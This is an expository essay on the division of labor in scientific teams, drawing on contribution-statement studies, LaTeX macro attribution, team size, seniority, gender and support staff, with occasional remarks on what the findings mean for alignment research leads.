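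Even an honest contribution statement usually records only whether someone worked on a task, not how much they did. Haeussler and Sauermann show in an appendix how to account for effort with an index that adds up the squares of each person's share of the work. An even split between two people scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, while a 95–5 split scores about 0.9. But the journal's form doesn't collect these shares. A research group in Calgary has begun to distinguish high from low contributions, which would help, though the team would have to agree on the levels.

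Some work doesn't fit any CRediT role well. Participants in the visualization survey said CRediT lacked roles for designing a study and recruiting subjects. Hosseini and colleagues have since placed the first under methodology and the second under project administration, where many authors wouldn't think to look. Another participant felt that CRediT fails to capture theoretical contributions that come from reflection and framing rather than data analysis. The same complaint could apply to theoretical alignment research, where much of the work would be listed under conceptualization.

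People who helped but are not authors normally don't appear in the statement, though a paper may thank them in its acknowledgments. *Dissecting the gender divide* (2025) compares the two kinds of record by fitting both into a simpler list of roles, and notes that acknowledgments don't typically mention conceptualization, administration or funding roles. If someone outside the author list suggested the central idea, neither record is likely to show it, and the team's grid would make conceptual work look more concentrated than it was.

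Studies of contribution records have focused on biomedical papers from PLOS, but *Beyond authorship*, a preprint by González-Salmón, Di Césare and colleagues, covers 714,732 papers published from 2017 to 2024 in PLOS and Elsevier journals. About 70% of these papers are in the physical sciences, where engineering, materials science and chemistry are the most common fields. Conceptualization and methodology were the pair of roles most often held by the same person. People who obtained funding rarely curated data. Conceptual roles thus tend to go together outside biomedicine too, although the sample covers only two publishers.

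### What source files reveal about writing

Another kind of record comes from LaTeX, a typesetting system common in mathematics, physics and computer science. Its users can define their own shorthand commands, called macros, and often reuse them from one paper to the next. *Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* uses these macros as signatures to work out who wrote what. Both this paper and its later version, *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (Yang, Pei and Wu, 2025), start from the source files of 1.6 million papers from 1991 to 2023.

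For every author, the researchers list the macros in that person's earlier papers. If a listed macro appears in a new joint paper, they attribute it to that author, or to several authors if it appears in the earlier work of each. In a 2012 paper by Huber and Lindner, 8 macros matched Huber's earlier papers and 40 matched Lindner's, so the researchers credit Huber with one sixth (8/48) of the writing and Lindner with five sixths. They found at least one such contribution in 730,914 papers.

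Headings in the source file show which section each macro appears in. Across 411,808 papers, first authors' macros were more concentrated in technical sections such as Methods and Results, and last authors' macros in conceptual ones such as the Introduction and Discussion. The later version adds an analysis of 61,931 papers in which the same person contributed to at least two major sections. People who wrote in one conceptual section tended to write in the others, and the technical sections formed a second cluster.

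The measure is how each author's own macros are spread across a paper's sections, so it does not show that last authors write the introductions. Suppose the first author has 20 macros in a paper, 5 of them in the introduction, and the last author has 4, 2 of them in the introduction. The last author has put half of her macros there, compared with a quarter for the first author, but the first author supplied more than twice as many. First authors do contribute more macros overall. The finding is that last authors lean toward conceptual sections in whatever they write. The sections counted as conceptual also include the acknowledgments, which require little conceptual work.

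The two versions differ mainly in how they check the method:

| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported contributions used as a check | 469 | 1,276 (1,274 in its table) |
| Precision | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Recall | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Correlation with editing records | 0.6 (Spearman, p < 0.05) | 0.50 (Pearson, p = 0.07) |
| Years given for the 411,808 papers | 1994–2020 | 1991–2023 |

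A precision of 0.88 means that 88% of the people the method identifies as writers are also listed as writers in the contribution statements. A recall of 0.69 means that the method finds 69% of the writers listed in the statements. Both figures barely changed when the sample nearly tripled. How good the precision is depends on how many authors claim to have written the paper. If 80% of them do, picking authors at random would give a precision of 0.80.

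The check against editing records is much weaker. The researchers counted the edits to two papers on Overleaf, an online LaTeX editor, which gave them 14 pairs of an author and a paper. The earlier version compares only the authors' ranks and reports a significant correlation. The later version uses a different coefficient, and its result isn't significant at the usual 5% level. Fourteen pairs from two papers are too few to establish whether the method matches the editing records. Both checks also concern writing in general, so neither tests whether the method assigns people to the right sections.

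The versions also list their authors in different orders. Pei comes first in the earlier one and Yang in the later one, with a note that the two contributed equally. A reader who relied on author order would draw different conclusions about who led the project depending on which version they read.

The method misses people who run the experiments, write the code or rewrite the prose without touching an equation, because their work leaves no macros. It also misses students writing a first paper, who have no earlier macros to match. Senior authors have an advantage because the method credits people with the macros in all their earlier papers, including joint papers that somebody else typed, so a supervisor can collect hundreds of macros from students. This might also affect the finding about sections, since a supervisor's macros from many projects may include a lot of general shorthand, which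 can appear anywhere, and less of the notation needed for one paper's methods.

The source files cover fields closer to alignment research than the biomedical statements do, including 76,749 papers in computer science. In computer science, the amount each author writes drops steeply from the first author to the later ones. In economics, where authors are often listed alphabetically, it barely changes with author position. The method therefore detects a known difference between fields, even if its estimate for any one author may be wrong.

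### When the two records agree or conflict

If a paper's contribution statement and source file both indicate that a student helped write it, the student probably did, since the macros in the file don't depend on what the coauthors negotiated. Agreement between the two records is weaker evidence for a supervisor, because both tend to err in the supervisor's favor. A senior author can claim a role she barely filled in the statement, and her source file can contain macros inherited from students who typed earlier papers.

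A contribution statement can conflict with the macros in a paper for several reasons. Suppose the statement says that a student and a supervisor wrote the paper, but only the supervisor's macros appear in it. The student may have received credit as a courtesy, or may have written every word of a first paper. Editing records would distinguish the two. Courtesy credit is more likely when an experienced author's macros are missing from a paper full of equations that she supposedly wrote, though she may have sent her comments by email.

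The two kinds of record also show the same broader pattern. In Larivière and colleagues' study of PLOS statements, technical tasks went more often to junior authors and conceptual ones to senior authors. Yang and colleagues consider their results consistent with this, although designing a study and writing its introduction are different activities. In González-Salmón and colleagues' data, 63% of first authors have the conceptualization role, compared with 48% of last authors. This contradicts the idea that only senior authors do the conceptual work. It is compatible with the macros, which show where each person concentrated, not who contributed most.

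## How the split changes with team size and field

Members of larger teams tend to specialize more. With only one colleague, the lab head in the cancer study would have had to split all the work between the two of them. With 15 people, she could have asked someone to only count cells. In Haeussler and Sauermann's 2016 working paper, the average member of a two-person team performs about 3.5 activities, or 80% of those listed on the team's paper. In teams of 14 or more, the average is about two activities, or 43%.

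Some of that drop is arithmetic. Somebody has to do each activity, so in a team of two the average share can't fall below 50%. In a team of 14 with five activities it can fall to 20%, because each member then needs to do only one. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Co-contributorship Network and Division of Labor in Individual Scientific Collaborations*, use a measure that removes this effect. It is 0 if a team divides its work as finely as it can and 1 if everyone does everything. For a grid with $N$ members, $K$ activities and $k$ ones, it is

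$$\frac{k-\max(N,K)}{NK-\max(N,K)}.$$

The cancer team's grid has 13 ones in 30 cells, which gives (13 − 6)/(30 − 6), or 0.29. Applied roughly to Haeussler and Sauermann's averages, the formula gives 0.60 for a team of two and 0.29 for a team of 14. The measure still falls by about half, so the division of labor increases with team size even after the correction. Lu and colleagues found the same tendency in 138,787 papers from PLOS journals. They compared each real grid with random ones in which every author had the same chance of doing each task, and found that the real grids became emptier relative to the random ones as team size increased.

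Specialization levels off in larger teams. The share of specialists, who do at most 20% of the listed activities, rises to about 30% in teams of 15 and then stops rising. The share of generalists, who do more than 60%, falls until teams have about ten members and then stays near 18%. At these rates, a team of 20 would have about six specialists and three or four generalists, with everyone else in between. These percentages are the same in the working paper and in the version published in 2020, which covers 12,964 papers, according to its press summary, *Scientists are more specialized in larger and interdisciplinary teams*.

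Haeussler and Sauermann suggest that large teams keep generalists because someone has to combine the team members' work. That is plausible, but a contribution statement can't confirm it. A doctoral student who did four of the five activities may have been the team's integrator, or the paper may have been the student's own project, with 19 people helping.

*The bureaucratization of science* supports this with a survey of scientific projects, which doesn't depend on contribution statements. It reports that larger projects have a more bureaucratic structure, and that the strength of this link depends on how interdependent the work in a field is. The papers Haeussler and Sauermann studied are also fairly old, from 2007 to 2011. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) reports that the average number of CRediT roles per author has fallen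 since language models became common, from 4.78 in 2022 to 4.56 in 2025.

### Why conceptual work spreads more slowly

The average hides a large difference between activities. The working paper gives the share of members who take part in each, and multiplying by team size turns the shares into people:

| | Share in teams of 2 | People | Share in teams of 20 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the paper | 90% | 1.8 | 32% | 6.4 |
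| Performing experiments | 63% | 1.3 | 51% | 10.2 |

A team of 20 has ten times as many members as a team of two and eight times as many experimenters, but only about three and a half times as many writers. Of the 18 additional people, about nine perform experiments and between four and five write. The number of people who conceive the study grows much as the number of writers does, and the number who analyze data grows at a rate between those of writers and experimenters.

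Small teams share conceptual work more widely than empirical work, and large teams do the opposite. The published version reports this reversal too. The pattern remains when Haeussler and Sauermann account for field, funding, country and number of institutions. On their fitted curves, going from three members to four lowers the share of members who write by about 8 percentage points and the share who perform experiments by less than one. The figures for the largest teams are less certain because only about 300 of the papers have more than 15 authors.

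Haeussler and Sauermann offer two explanations. Each project may need a roughly fixed amount of conceptual work. If the cancer study had used ten times as many cell lines, the technician would have had ten times as many dishes to count, but the lab head would still have had one question to formulate. Alternatively, a large project may need plenty of conceptual work, but that work may be hard to divide, because two people can't each design half of an experiment without constantly talking to each other.

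The difference matters to a lead deciding whether to hire more juniors. If the amount of conceptual work is fixed, hiring people for bench work adds little to her own load beyond supervision. If conceptual work grows with the project but can't be divided, each extension of the project gives the same few people more work, and hiring juniors doesn't relieve them.

The head counts do not easily fit the simplest version of the fixed-amount explanation. If writing took two people on every project, a team of 20 would have two writers, but these teams have about six. However, the old PLOS form recorded commenting on a draft and writing a complete first draft in the same way if the team counted both as writing, so six listed writers might be two people who wrote and four who sent corrections. CRediT separates these cases by having different roles for drafting and revising. *Investigating the division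 of scientific labor using the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)* (Larivière, Pontille and Sugimoto, 2021) applied the taxonomy to 30,054 PLOS papers from 2017 and 2018 to study how the division of labor relates to the number of authors, their positions and the roles that one person combines.

Low decomposability can't fully explain the split for writing either. The macros in *Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* suggest that teams divide the work on a manuscript to some extent. Macros can't show whether teams can also divide the work of choosing a question.

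Another possible explanation is that large teams have a lot of bench work to begin with, since labs often hire more people when they have many experiments to run. The pattern would then appear even if conceptual work were easy to divide. Haeussler and Sauermann acknowledge that teams choose their size partly with the division of labor in mind.

Separating these explanations would require data on how many hours each person spent on each activity. If conceptual work is a fixed amount, the total hours spent on it should be about the same in small and large projects. If it grows but is hard to divide, the hours per person should rise while the number of people doing it hardly changes. Contribution statements don't record hours, so the biomedical evidence doesn't show which situation a lead is in, and a lead in alignment research has even less evidence to use.

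### Which activities go together

The working paper also puts numbers on the links between activities. With a person's other activities held constant, the figures show how much more or less likely someone is to have done the activity in the column if they also did the one in the row, in percentage points:

| | Wrote | Analyzed | Performed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conceived** | +42 | +9 | +2 |
| **Performed** | −3 | +8 | – |
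| **Supplied materials** | −2 | −9 | −17 |
| **Analyzed** | +24 | – | +8 |
| **Wrote** | – | +31 | −4 |

Conceiving the study and writing it up are the most strongly linked tasks. Analysis is also linked far more strongly to writing than to experiments. The statistician in the cancer study fits this pattern, as does the technician, who never opened the data file. A lead who delegates analysis as part of the bench work would therefore be departing from what most of these biomedical teams do.

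Haeussler and Sauermann attribute the links between activities mainly to interdependence. Writing requires someone to combine the idea with the results, so it is efficient for the writer to have worked on both. They also suggest that some activities may simply draw on similar knowledge. Supplying materials is the activity most clearly separate from the others. Teams also need it least often, since only 70% of the papers list it.

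Larivière and colleagues found the same clusters in their 87,002 papers. Writing, analysis and conception tend to go together, and people who perform experiments and also do something else mostly analyze data. This is weaker confirmation than the sample size suggests, because both samples come from PLOS, largely from the same journal, and cover overlapping years. The same is true of Lu and colleagues' papers, which date from 2006 to 2015.

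### Doing one thing and working alone

A person can be isolated in a team by doing only one activity, or by doing an activity that nobody else does. Haeussler and Sauermann measure how many activities someone performs. Lu and colleagues look at whether anyone else was listed for the same ones. They draw each paper as a network in which a line between two authors counts the tasks they share, and a loop from an author back to herself counts the tasks she did alone. They then sort authors into three types:

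- *Specialists* did all their tasks alone.
- *Team-players* shared every task with at least one coauthor.
- *Versatiles* did some tasks alone and shared others.

Lu and colleagues use "specialist" differently from Haeussler and Sauermann, and "lone specialist" would be a less confusing name for Lu and colleagues' type. In the cancer study, the technician and the pathologist are both specialists by Haeussler and Sauermann's cut-off. For Lu and colleagues, only the pathologist is a specialist, because nobody else supplied materials. Everyone else is a team-player, including the technician, because the student and the postdoc also performed experiments.

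Lone specialists are rare. Teams of more than five have about 0.075 lone specialists per paper, or one for every 13 papers, and about 0.35 versatiles per paper. In the largest teams, around 95% of authors are team-players. For the smallest teams, Lu and colleagues give rough figures of 15% lone specialists, 55% versatiles and 45% team-players. These add up to more than 100%, so they show only that working alone is much more common in small teams.

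People credited with the same task didn't necessarily work on it together. The student and the technician may count cells at different doses without speaking for a week, but the network still links them. Some of those team-players probably worked alone.

Lu and colleagues noticed that lone specialists don't disappear as teams grow, and they infer that some tasks have to be done individually. One of their own tests weakens this inference. They shuffled the assignments within each paper, keeping the number of tasks per author and authors per task the same, and the shuffled teams contained about as many lone specialists and versatiles as the real ones. If a paper has an author with only one task and a task with only one author, the two will sometimes be matched by chance, so lone specialists can appear even when every task could be shared.

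The shuffled teams don't reproduce which tasks people do alone. Compared with those teams, lone specialists in the real teams supplied materials much more often and performed experiments much less often. Among the less common tasks, they tended to supervise, revise the paper, or do peripheral work such as collecting samples or managing a database. Lu and colleagues suspect that the type combines two very different kinds of people, senior investigators and occasional helpers. Versatiles often obtained the funding or designed software and models. Team-players did most of the data interpretation, which fits the idea that interpretation involves a lot of discussion.

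Larivière and colleagues found that an author with a single task has most likely performed experiments, so Lu and colleagues seem wrong to conclude from these results that authors rarely perform only experiments. The two sets of results are compatible if many people, like the technician, do only experiments but do them alongside others. Experiments need several people, and at least one of them usually takes part in the analysis too. The person who supplies materials, by contrast, often does nothing else and often has no one sharing the task. For example, a team can hand over a shipment of tumor samples and hear little more about it.

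### Seniority and position on the author list

Larivière and colleagues estimated each author's seniority from the years since their first publication:

| Activity | Mean years since first publication |
|---|---|
| Conceived and designed | 13.2 |
| Contributed materials | 12.7 |
| Wrote | 12.6 |
| Analyzed | 10.5 |
| Performed experiments | 6.8 |

Performing experiments is the most common task for authors up to about seven years after their first paper, and the least common after about 14 years. Younger authors also do more analysis, but it remains a common task throughout the 30 years that the comparison covers. Senior people supply the materials, presumably because having materials to share requires a reputation and a budget.

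Larivière and colleagues describe this as a shift from technical to conceptual work as researchers age. But they compared different people at different career stages and didn't follow anyone over time. Someone who began publishing 20 years earlier may have started under different customs, and many people who performed experiments left research without moving on to conceptual work.

A mean of 6.8 years is also quite high for work often seen as a beginner's job. A few veterans who still do bench work can raise the average, but it suggests that many experimenters had finished their training some time before. Biomedical teams that delegate experiments often give them to experienced people, so newcomers given the same work by a lead in alignment research may need more direction.

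Middle authors take part in the fewest tasks on a paper. First authors took part in more than 82% of tasks in every discipline, and more than 90% in a few. Last authors took part in 60% to 68% of tasks, and middle authors in from 42% in biomedical research to 59% in professional fields.

These numbers suggest that the generalists who remain in large teams are mostly the first and last authors. First authors are far above Haeussler and Sauermann's 60% cut-off, and last authors are at or slightly above it. In a team of 15, a generalist share of 18% means two or three people, who would be the first author, the last author and perhaps one more. Neither study checks this directly. If it is right, large teams add members almost entirely in the middle of the author list and keep a core about the size of a two-person team.

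### Differences between fields

Larivière and colleagues found the most division of labor in biomedical research and clinical medicine, where at most 10% of authors contributed to all five activities and 27% to 29% contributed to only one. In mathematics, physics and professional fields, about a quarter contributed to all five, and those who contributed to only one were the smallest group. Psychology, engineering, chemistry and biology lie in between, with authors most often contributing to two activities, while authors in the social sciences most often contributed to three.

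The work that qualifies someone for authorship also differs by field. In biomedical research, clinical medicine and chemistry, the most common contribution was data analysis. In the other nine fields it was writing, which around 70% of authors did in biology and engineering and around 80% did in mathematics and physics. In mathematics and physics, authors who did only one task were more likely to have written than to have performed experiments, the reverse of the pattern in biomedical research.

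The sample is too limited to show that theoretical work can't be divided, or to extend that conclusion to the more mathematical kind of alignment research. Mathematics and physics each account for less than 1% of the sample, or fewer than 870 papers, and a mathematician who publishes with PLOS is probably not typical of the field. It is also unclear what "performed the experiments" means on a paper that has none.

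Conventions about credit may also affect how evenly work appears to be divided. Larivière and colleagues attribute the even split in mathematics to the theoretical nature of the work, which keeps collaboration low, but they doubt that physicists contribute equally. High energy physicists are generous with authorship and may be just as generous when they fill in a contribution form.

Mathematicians write in small teams, and members of small teams do a larger share of the activities in any field. Larivière and colleagues didn't compare teams of equal size across fields, so some of the difference in division of labor between mathematics and medicine may arise because mathematics papers have two or three authors and medical papers have six. Ignoring team size can mislead badly in this kind of data. In Haeussler and Sauermann's working paper, the link between division of labor and citations changes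 direction once they compare teams of the same size.

### New fields and mixed disciplines

Haeussler and Sauermann held team size constant when they compared new fields with established ones. They called a field novel if its main professional society was founded after 1970, as in biotechnology or computational biology. By this definition, 21% of the papers were in novel fields. The share of activities each team member performed was 1.1 percentage points lower in these fields. Most of the difference came from experiments, where the share of members taking part was 5.1 points lower. The share who took part in writing was 1.4 points higher.

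One explanation is that new methods take a long time to learn, so a team trains only a few people in them. Another, based on Jones's burden of knowledge, is that researchers in new fields have more to learn and gain more from specializing if those fields build on old ones instead of replacing them.

This result need not contradict the argument that surprises make specialization less worthwhile, because it concerns new fields and the argument concerns unpredictable projects. A paper that applies a standard sequencing method may belong to a novel field by this definition and still report a routine project. Someone in an old field may be attempting something nobody has tried. The founding date of a society is a poor indicator of how often a team will have to change its plans, so the result is weak evidence about young fields such as alignment research, where many of the projects are also new.

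In the working paper, interdisciplinary teams divided their labor less than single-field teams, mostly because more of their members did empirical work. Members of teams whose paper listed four or more fields performed 1.9 points more of the activities than members of single-field teams. The share of members who analyzed data was 5.7 points higher, and the share who performed experiments was 3.1 points higher. Haeussler and Sauermann thought that interdisciplinary projects need a wider range of empirical techniques, so a team can't leave the empirical work to one or two people. These differences are small next to the 37 points that separate teams of two from teams of 14.

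The published version, which reversed the overall finding, also separates teams of field specialists from teams of people with mixed backgrounds. The working paper can't do this because it counts the fields a paper covers, not the fields each team member knows. A sensor built by an engineer and a biologist would carry the same two field labels as one built by two bio-engineers. The engineer and the biologist have reason to divide the activities wherever one of them lacks the skill, whereas the bio-engineers could swap jobs. But the bio-engineers can also divide the work more easily, because each understands what the other needs from a handoff. Which effect is stronger probably varies with the project, so a count that groups both kinds of team together could be associated with either more or less division of labor.

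## Which people get which roles

In the cancer study, the student and the technician counted cells and the lab head chose the question. Most biomedical teams divide the work in a similar way. In *The relation between contribution statements and academic age*, Escabias and Robinson-Garcia (2022) looked at the tasks that authors reported on 72,315 PLOS papers. Experiments made up 30.4% of the tasks for authors in their first five years of publishing, but 7.2% for authors who had started at least 30 years earlier. This agrees with what Larivière and colleagues found about seniority, which is expected because the two studies draw on largely the same papers.

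The other figures in Escabias and Robinson-Garcia's table are harder to use. They show data analysis increasing with seniority, but the paper's regressions, which cover teams of two to four, show it decreasing relative to every task except experiments. The table's column headings are probably in the wrong order.

### Roles over a career

Most papers have no contribution statement, so statements alone can't show what someone did over a whole career. Robinson-Garcia, Costas and colleagues (2020), in *Task specialization across research careers*, estimated the missing information. They began with 70,694 PLOS papers in medicine and the life sciences and fitted a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. It relates the five PLOS activities to seven facts about a paper and its author:

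- the author's position in the list, years since first publication and average number of papers per year
- the type of document and the number of authors, institutions and countries

The researchers then applied the model to 6.2 million papers by 222,925 authors. For the second of six authors on a 1998 paper, three years into her career, the model might give an 80% chance that she performed experiments and a 30% chance that she helped write the paper.

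Robinson-Garcia and colleagues tested the model by repeatedly fitting it to nine-tenths of the PLOS data and predicting the rest. Its predictions were wrong about 6–8% of the time for each activity. The test covered only PLOS papers, and they acknowledge that the model may do worse in other journals or fields.

For each author, they took the median probability of each activity at four career stages. They then looked for a few extreme profiles, or archetypes, and described every author as a mixture of them. Someone who is 60% one type and 40% another counts as the first. Three types emerged:

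- *Leaders* are likely to do everything except experiments, especially conceiving the study and writing.
- *Specialized* researchers mostly perform experiments and analyze data, with analysis overtaking experiments by mid-career.
- *Supporting* researchers have fairly low probabilities for all activities.

Junior researchers of the "Specialized" type usually take part in more than two activities per paper, so they aren't specialists in Haeussler and Sauermann's sense. They are more likely than Supporting juniors to take part in each activity except supplying materials.

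The Leader type does not appear in the first five years of publishing, nor the Specialized type after 30 years. In that last stage, 66% of researchers are Supporting, perhaps because they leave the leading role to younger colleagues. Some of this pattern comes from the model, which uses career length and author position to predict roles, so it can assign different roles to a young first author and an old last author who did the same work.

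### Who stays in research

Robinson-Garcia and colleagues also report how many researchers of each type reached the next career stage:

| Current stage | Years since first paper | Leader | Specialized | Supporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | Under 5 | – | 93% | 83% |
| Early career | 5 to 15 | 84% | 30% | 16% |
| Mid-career | 15 to 30 | 37% | 1% | 2% |

These percentages can't be read as the chances of staying in science because of how the sample was chosen. Every author in it had published in a PLOS journal between 2006 and 2013, and the publication records end in 2017. An author who started in 1985 must therefore have reached mid-career, because she was still publishing at least 21 years later, while one who started in 2005 can't have reached it in the 12 years before the records end. The sample allows both outcomes, reaching mid-career or not, only for people who started between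 1992 and 2002.

The recent starters probably also look less like Leaders, since the records end before many of them would take over projects. Some of the gap between 84% and 30% would then appear even if people's roles had no effect on whether they stayed. Robinson-Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that they mixed generations, but still conclude that Specialized and Supporting researchers have more difficulty progressing.

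They also found that 98% of those who reached the last stage had been Specialized as juniors. This is limited evidence for starting at the bench, because 87% of junior men and 84% of junior women were Specialized. Most survivors would have been Specialized as juniors even if the role made no difference.

A better approach is to follow everyone who enters a field in the same period, as Milojević, Radicchi and Walsh did for three fields over half a century in *Changing demographics of scientific careers* (2018). They covered 71,164 researchers in astronomy, 20,704 in ecology and 17,646 in robotics, according to Georgia Tech's *Study Finds Dramatic Growth in Numbers of “Supporting Scientists” on Research Teams* (2018). The share who spent their whole publishing career as supporting authors, never leading a paper, rose from 25% in the 1960s to 60%. The time it took for half of a cohort to stop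 publishing fell from 35 years to five.

These fields are outside biomedicine, and robotics is fairly close to AI research. But the rise in supporting careers doesn't necessarily mean that newcomers do less important work. If leading means being first author, half the authors on two-person papers lead, compared with 17% on six-person papers. Larger teams would therefore produce more supporting careers even if everyone kept doing the same tasks. Short careers have a similar effect, because a student who publishes one paper as a middle author and then leaves for industry has spent her whole publishing career in a supporting role.

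In *Gender and Attrition in the Changing Organization of Scientific Work*, Woo and Lee compared how quickly supporting and lead authors stop publishing. They followed 658,049 authors with US affiliations who started between 1951 and 2012 in biology, chemistry, psychology and sociology. They counted anyone with at least one first-author paper as a lead author. Among authors still publishing in the natural sciences, supporting authors stopped at a rate 83.7% higher than lead authors. In the social sciences, the rate was 129.4% higher.

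The definition also inflates this difference, since a longer career gives someone more chances to be first author. Woo and Lee found that people who become lead authors tend to do so early, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it.

Division of labor in the laboratory also can't be the only reason careers have shortened. Sidelmann and Grimstrup (*Competition and survival in modern academia*, 2025) found a similar decline in theoretical high-energy physics, where there are no experiments to delegate. Nearly all authors who started before the 1980s were still active more than a decade later, but by the 2010s this was true of half or fewer. Another likely cause, according to Milojević and colleagues, is that universities have awarded many more doctorates without creating a similar number of academic positions.

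### Women and experimental work

*Is science built on the shoulders of women?* (Macaluso, Larivière and colleagues, 2016) examined more than 85,000 PLOS articles from 2008 to 2013. Women were significantly more likely than men to perform experiments, and men were more likely to do each of the other four activities. Haeussler and Sauermann's *Scientists are more specialized in larger and interdisciplinary teams* also reports that women take part in experiments more than in conceptual work, though the two studies' samples overlap.

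Under Robinson-Garcia and colleagues' role types, 43% of early-career men were Leaders, compared with 27% of women. The shares were 77% and 65% in mid-career, and 35% and 31% in late career. Their model doesn't use an author's sex, so a man and a woman with the same publication record get the same predicted roles. If a lab head gave women more bench work than men in the same position on the author list, the predictions wouldn't reflect it. The percentages therefore show how men's and women's publication records differ, and the difference in their actual tasks may be larger.

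Macaluso and colleagues found that the gender gap in experimental work stayed constant across academic age (years since first paper). Age therefore can't be the whole explanation, even though younger researchers do more experiments and women may be younger on average. Rank could still explain the gap, because ten years after their first papers, one researcher may run a lab while another is still a postdoc.

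Women may also be more common in fields where most authors work at the bench. A comparison within one field avoids this problem. *Gender inequities in patterns of authorship contributions in dentistry* (2026) found no significant difference between men and women in any of the contributions it examined, including conception, data collection and writing, but its sample was too small to rule one out. Women made up 36.9% of those who wrote the manuscript (95% confidence interval 29.3% to 45.2%) and 32.8% of those who didn't. Among first authors, women reported collecting data more often than men did.

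A survey described in *Women are credited less in science than men* (2022) makes the picture more complicated. It asked 1,371 men and 926 women what they had done to earn authorship on a recent paper:

| Role | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptualization | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| Data curation | 37.4% | 44.4% |
| Writing the original draft | 45.7% | 52.5% |

The difference in conceptualization isn't significant at the 5% level, but the other two are. So women reported doing more writing than men, whereas the PLOS statements show them doing less. One reason may be that respondents described only their own work. The survey also includes only people who became authors, so if women have to do more than men to be named, the women surveyed will have done more on average.

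Preference is the hardest explanation to test, because a contribution statement shows who did a task but not who asked for it or was offered it. Woo and Lee's historical figures offer indirect evidence. In chemistry, 88.3% of men and 52.6% of women who started in the 1950s became lead authors. By 2010–2012, the figures were 67.0% and 64.6%. The gap shrank from 36 percentage points to about two, mostly because more men moved into supporting careers. In biology, the share of lead authors fell for both groups, from 87.1% to 63.7% for men and from 67.4% to 62.3% for women.

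A fixed difference in what men and women want can't easily explain such a rapid change. The change is consistent with Macaluso and colleagues' result, because a woman who performs all the experiments on a paper and is its first author counts as a lead author. Women can therefore lead papers almost as often as men and still do more of the bench work.

The roles women held in the past also seem to partly explain why they left research sooner. Across the whole period, women's hazard of leaving was 14.1% higher than men's in the natural sciences and 5.6% higher in the social sciences. Woo and Lee estimate that women's supporting roles accounted for a substantial part of the difference in the natural sciences, and that this part has shrunk as men took up the same roles. *Quantifying attrition in science*, which covers 38 countries, likewise finds that leaving science has become less gendered.

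### Permanent support roles

Some people do support work as a career and don't expect to run a lab. A technician prepares samples and operates instruments. A staff scientist often has a doctorate and is an expert in one technique, such as electron microscopy, but doesn't lead a research group. A laboratory manager orders supplies, keeps shared equipment working and shows newcomers how things are done. A research software engineer writes and maintains the code that a project depends on.

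Universities don't always make these jobs permanent, even when they have a permanent need for them. According to Georgia Tech, some supporting scientists move from one temporary assignment to another under titles such as "research scientist" or "postdoctoral fellow". *The career paths of researchers in long-term employment on short-term contracts* (Menard and Shinton, 2022) cites an estimate that a third of university researchers in the United Kingdom have worked on temporary contracts for more than ten years. In Italy, a recovery plan put more than €11 billion into research after the pandemic and created thousands of positions. *Science's temporary workforce* (Paterlini, 2026) reports that the first contracts are now expiring and many of the people hired face the same insecurity as before. Contribution statements don't list contracts or job titles, so the studies of PLOS papers can't show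 whether temporary staff get different tasks from permanent staff with the same experience.

When someone in a support role leaves, the team can lose their tacit knowledge. In *The Cycle of Doubt*, Woo and Walsh (2025) studied how scientists in a laboratory cope with failures in producing data. Preparing samples, synthesizing chemicals and running instruments can all go wrong in unexpected ways, and scientists have to make a series of decisions after each failure. Woo and Walsh cite earlier research on this point, including Barley and Bechky's 1994 study of laboratory technicians.

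Suppose the technician in the cancer study finds that half the cells in a dish have died. The drug may have killed them, the incubator may have been too warm, or someone may have left the dish out too long. She remembers that dishes from the top shelf dry out faster, so she moves the next batch down a shelf and the problem disappears. The paper will give the temperature and the number of days, but probably not the shelf. Someone who repeats the experiment from the paper alone may make the same mistake and lose a month.

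Bovenberg (2023), in *Craft Knowledge and the Advancement of Science*, treats this as craft knowledge in a study of support staff at shared research facilities. Publications have long left out both such knowledge and the people who have it. Shapin (1989), in *The Invisible Technician*, describes the paid assistants of the 17th-century chemist Robert Boyle, who did much of the work in his experiments but rarely appear by name in his reports. A modern contribution statement may name the technician, but "performed the experiments" doesn't describe the technician's craft knowledge.

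This makes a technician more expensive to replace than her list of tasks suggests. It also means a lead who plans work from published methods will underestimate how much judgment a supposedly routine task requires.

### What a junior learns by executing

A junior researcher given a finished design can often produce results quickly, because the lead has already decided what to compare and what would count as an answer. But choosing a problem requires practice in making those decisions. A student may count cells for three years, become excellent at it and still not know which experiment to propose next.

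Most biomedical researchers begin with experiments and analysis, including nearly all of those in Robinson-Garcia and colleagues' sample whose careers lasted 30 years, so the evidence doesn't suggest that bench work is a bad start. Woo and Walsh's subject shows that execution can involve judgment. Someone who has to work out why an experiment failed learns when to distrust results, which is a large part of interpreting them.

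But the juniors who went on to long careers probably did more than carry out the work. In Robinson-Garcia and colleagues' model, Specialized juniors were more likely than Supporting ones to help conceive papers, write them and perform experiments. They were in the middle of the author list on about half of their papers, compared with nearly three-quarters for Supporting juniors. The physicists sampled in *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle* (2012) also tended to start with papers of their own. They were first or only authors on about two-thirds of their papers in their first few years, and on only about 20% by their fifteenth year.

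Early output seems to matter more for lead authors than for supporting authors. Georgia Tech reports that lead authors who published more in their first five years tended to stay longer, but that nothing the researchers examined predicted how long supporting authors would stay. Milojević and colleagues say that early output doesn't reliably predict who will stay, even among lead authors.

None of these studies measured whether juniors had learned to choose good problems, and staying in research is a poor measure of that skill. A capable researcher may leave for a better job, and someone who never has an original idea may stay for decades as a valued expert in one technique. Leads may also give the most interesting projects to students who already seem promising, and those students would then have longer careers even if the projects taught them nothing.

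A lead also has a practical reason not to train people, since training can take years to save the lead any time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that handing a student a finished design takes 10 hours of the lead's time per project. Letting the student develop the design takes 40 hours the first time, because the lead has to discuss several bad plans, but only 5 hours on each later project. After $n$ projects, the lead has spent $10n$ hours with the first approach and $40 + 5(n-1)$ with the second. The totals are equal at seven projects. If each project takes eight months, training the student starts to save the lead time only after almost five years.

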